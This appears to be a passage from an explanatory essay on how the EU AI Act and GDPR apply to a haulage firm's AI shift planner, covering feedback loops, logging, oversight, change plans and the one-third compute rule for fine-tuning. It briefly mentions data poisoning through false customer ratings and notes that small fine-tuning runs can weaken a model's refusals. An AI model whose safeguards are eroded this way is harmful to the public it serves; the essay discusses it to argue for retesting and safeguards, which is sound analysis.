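As provider, the firm has to manage risks, document the planner and check that it meets the Act's requirements before using it. For employment systems, the European Commission's *Article 43* page describes an internal check with no outside body involved. Regulators can inspect the firm's work later.

The company's training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the company must examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination. The dispatch logs record which drivers earlier dispatchers favoured, and the customer ratings may reflect traffic as much as driving. If customers mostly leave ratings when a parcel is late, drivers on congested city routes will get more bad ratings than equally good drivers in the countryside.

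The planner must also log events automatically, and the firm has to keep the logs for at least six months. A useful entry would record the model version, the data it used about each driver, the ranking and any change the dispatcher made. The firm should keep the old weights for as long as the logs, so that if a driver complains in June about a shift in February, it can still run the model it used then.

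The Act requires human overseers who understand the planner's limits, know that they may trust it too much, and can override or stop it. A dispatcher who has 20 minutes to approve 600 assignments has two seconds for each. The European Commission describes this problem at a ride-hailing company, where oversight exists formally but drivers' appeals rarely change their pay. The haulage firm could instead have the dispatcher spend a minute on each of the 20 drivers whose rankings changed most, with the reasons on the screen. As an employer, the firm must also tell the drivers and their representatives about the planner before using it.

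### When the planner's decisions become its training data

Under the fourth paragraph of Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once in use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also deal with any loops that remain (European Commission, *Article 15*).

Suppose Marta and Jonas drive equally well. On easy routes, 95 percent of either driver's ratings are good, and on hard routes 80 percent are. If e is the share of a driver's routes that are easy, the expected percentage of good ratings is

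80 + 15e

In the first month Marta happens to get more of the easy routes. The planner treats her better ratings as a sign of skill and gives her more easy routes the next month.

| Month | Marta's easy routes | Jonas's easy routes | Marta's good ratings | Jonas's good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 89% | 86% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 92% | 83% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 80% |

The gap grows from 3 points to 15 even though their driving doesn't differ. The planner would also do well in an accuracy test, because it predicts that Marta will get better ratings and she does. A shop that keeps selling out has the same problem when it trains a model on its own sales.

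The firm could compare drivers only on the same kind of route, where Marta and Jonas have identical ratings. This stops working by the third month, because Marta has no hard routes and Jonas has no easy ones. The firm therefore has to keep some overlap, for example by assigning a tenth of the shifts at random and giving the ratings from those shifts extra weight.

It is less clear which systems the rule covers. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Monthly retraining probably qualifies, but a firm might argue that it doesn't if an engineer starts and checks each run. A model with frozen weights could produce the same loop if its input included last month's ratings. It would not be learning, but Jonas would be no better off. The rules on risk management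 and data would still require the firm to look for this bias, so it has little to gain from the narrower reading.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. Under that reading, a loop like this one is easy to miss because the planner's performance, by its own measure, improves every month.

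Article 15 also requires protection against data poisoning, where outsiders manipulate the training data. If a driver's friends posted false complaints about a rival, the planner could learn from them. The article refers to "unauthorised third parties", but a customer with a genuine account is arguably authorised to leave a rating, even a dishonest one. The firm should limit how much any one customer's ratings count, whether or not the article covers dishonest ratings.

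### Changes planned in advance

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Changes in the behaviour of a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

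| Change to the planner | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on new ratings, within documented limits | No new assessment |
| An unplanned repair that doesn't affect compliance | No new assessment |
| Unplanned training on dashboard-camera footage | New assessment if it affects compliance, for example with the rules on data or accuracy |
| Use of the rankings to choose whom to dismiss | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

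The rule would be unworkable without this exception, since a model like Cursor's could need a new assessment every five hours. But Article 43 does not specify how detailed the plan must be. If the haulage firm wrote only that it would "retrain the model on new data", it could claim that almost any result was planned.

A better plan would specify the data, the tests and the results that would stop a release. To catch a gradual decline, the firm might require each version's accuracy to stay within 2 points of the originally assessed version's. It might also require that no group of drivers lose more than 5 percent of its well-paid shifts.

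American rules for medical software use a similar idea but give the regulator more control. Since 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to include a "predetermined change control plan" when it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device. According to the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may still need one.

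In the American system, government reviewers can reject a vague plan before the changes affect any patient, whereas the haulage firm writes and approves its own plan. There are far too few outside reviewers to check every shift planner in Europe, and a bad roster is usually less dangerous than a missed stroke. Regulators could get part of the benefit of outside review by publishing template plans for common uses and inspecting a sample of firms' plans.

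The July 2026 amendments also leave it unclear whether retraining ends the exemption for older systems. A planner already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.) According to the Act's original preamble, a significant change means much the same as a substantial modification. But an older planner has never had a first assessment, so it has no documented plan that could cover its retraining. A regulator could conclude that the exemption ends with the first monthly update that alters the planner's behaviour in an important way. The firm could reply that retraining changes the weights but not the design. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a firm that rushes to launch before the deadline risks losing the exemption when it retrains the planner.

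### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A different part of the Act covers the makers of general-purpose models, whatever the models are used for. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible after someone fine-tunes such a model. The European Commission addressed this question in guidelines in July 2025. Its *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

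A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The model does about two operations per weight to process each token, and training takes about four more to work out the adjustments. If the haulage firm tunes all 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, it uses

6 · 8 × 10⁹ · 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. The firm is below it by a factor of about 208,000. To cross it, the firm would have to train on some 21 trillion tokens, about a hundred times the size of Thomson Reuters' mixture.

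Companies often can't find out how much computing went into a model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fixed thresholds for such cases: a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for most models, and a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful class. The haulage firm is still about 7,000 times below the lower threshold. In this example, though, that threshold is a thirtieth of the ordinary one, so a company making a very large modification has a good reason to ask the model's maker how much computing the model actually took.

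Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. In the customer-support studies, small tuning runs weakened models' refusals. A company could do the same with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute, yet exceed the threshold with a harmless change such as adding a language.

Still, the rule does less damage than this comparison suggests. A company that crosses the threshold mainly has to document its modification, respect copyright and summarise its training data. If the modified model has stopped refusing harmful requests, those duties would not fix that, and for most models they do not include a safety test. The threshold also does not affect whether a use is high-risk. The haulage firm is far below the threshold for a model provider, but it still has the full duties of a provider of a high-risk system because of what its planner does.

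The rules leave a gap for uses that are not on the high-risk list. If the firm tunes the same model into a customer-service assistant, it is normally neither the provider of the model nor of a high-risk system, even if the tuning makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. Some transparency duties apply, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine, but the high-risk and general-purpose rules don't require the firm to retest the model's refusals. It would be better to require retesting after any change to the weights of a model that the public can use. The test could be small, so that a short tuning run didn't lead to months of paperwork.

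### Employees' and customers' records

European data-protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the planner. The AI Act leaves this law almost entirely unaffected, so the delay to the Act's high-risk duties does not give the firm more time to comply with it.

The firm needs a legal basis for training on personal data. Drivers' consent will rarely be valid, because people can't freely refuse an employer who controls their shifts. The firm would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, and would have to show that it needs the data and that its interests outweigh the effect on the drivers. It collected the dispatch logs to deliver parcels, so it also has to show that scoring drivers is compatible with that purpose or find a separate justification. Customers' names and addresses add nothing to a shift ranking, so the firm should remove them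 before training.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision when others rely on it heavily. It would therefore be a weak defence for a company to say that a dispatcher makes the final decision if the dispatcher accepts nearly every ranking.

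Checking for discrimination can require the data that the law protects most. To find out whether the planner disadvantages drivers with a disability, the firm may need health records. The July 2026 amendments allow the firm to use them in exceptional cases, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The firm has to restrict access to the records and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

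If Jonas leaves and asks the firm to delete his data, the firm normally has a month to respond. It may keep what another law obliges it to keep, such as payroll records. It must delete the rest from the dispatch archive and the training set, but his ratings have also influenced the model's weights. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat the model as anonymous, the firm would have to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The Board also noted that authorities can order a company to retrain or delete a model it developed unlawfully.

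If each monthly version starts from last month's weights, Jonas's ratings keep affecting the model indefinitely. If the firm instead starts each time from the original download and trains on the current records, his influence disappears at the next update. Retraining from the original takes little compute at the firm's scale. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in 3 hours and 20 minutes. The firm would still have to delete the old weights once it no longer needed them to explain past decisions.

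### Lighter or stricter duties

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by noting that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. A small firm can hardly show that its training data are "sufficiently representative" if nobody has agreed how to measure that. The one-third rule also means that thousands of companies do not have to document minor changes as if they had built a new model.

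Strict duties can also discourage repairs. Suppose the haulage firm had bought its planner and noticed that it was unfair to Jonas. Retraining the planner to fix this might make the firm the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Otherwise the firm would remain a deployer, which must still monitor the system and report serious problems. The law should not make the repair the more expensive choice. Regulators could treat a correction as planned when the original supplier has approved it and the firm has tested the result.

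Critics worry more about employers who escape their duties. In *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Yusifli (2025) questions the Act's reliance on employers' obligations to protect workers. The haulage firm classifies and assesses its own planner and writes the plan for future changes, so a careless or dishonest firm could go wrong at every stage without anyone outside noticing. The drivers also have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, possibly much longer if their employer launches the planner before December 2027. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement.

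The argument for delay is convincing for formal assessments, which depend on standards and working authorities. It is much weaker for the feedback loop, because Jonas loses good shifts during the delay and the firm doesn't need a European standard to compare drivers on the same routes, assign some shifts at random or keep a copy of last month's model weights.
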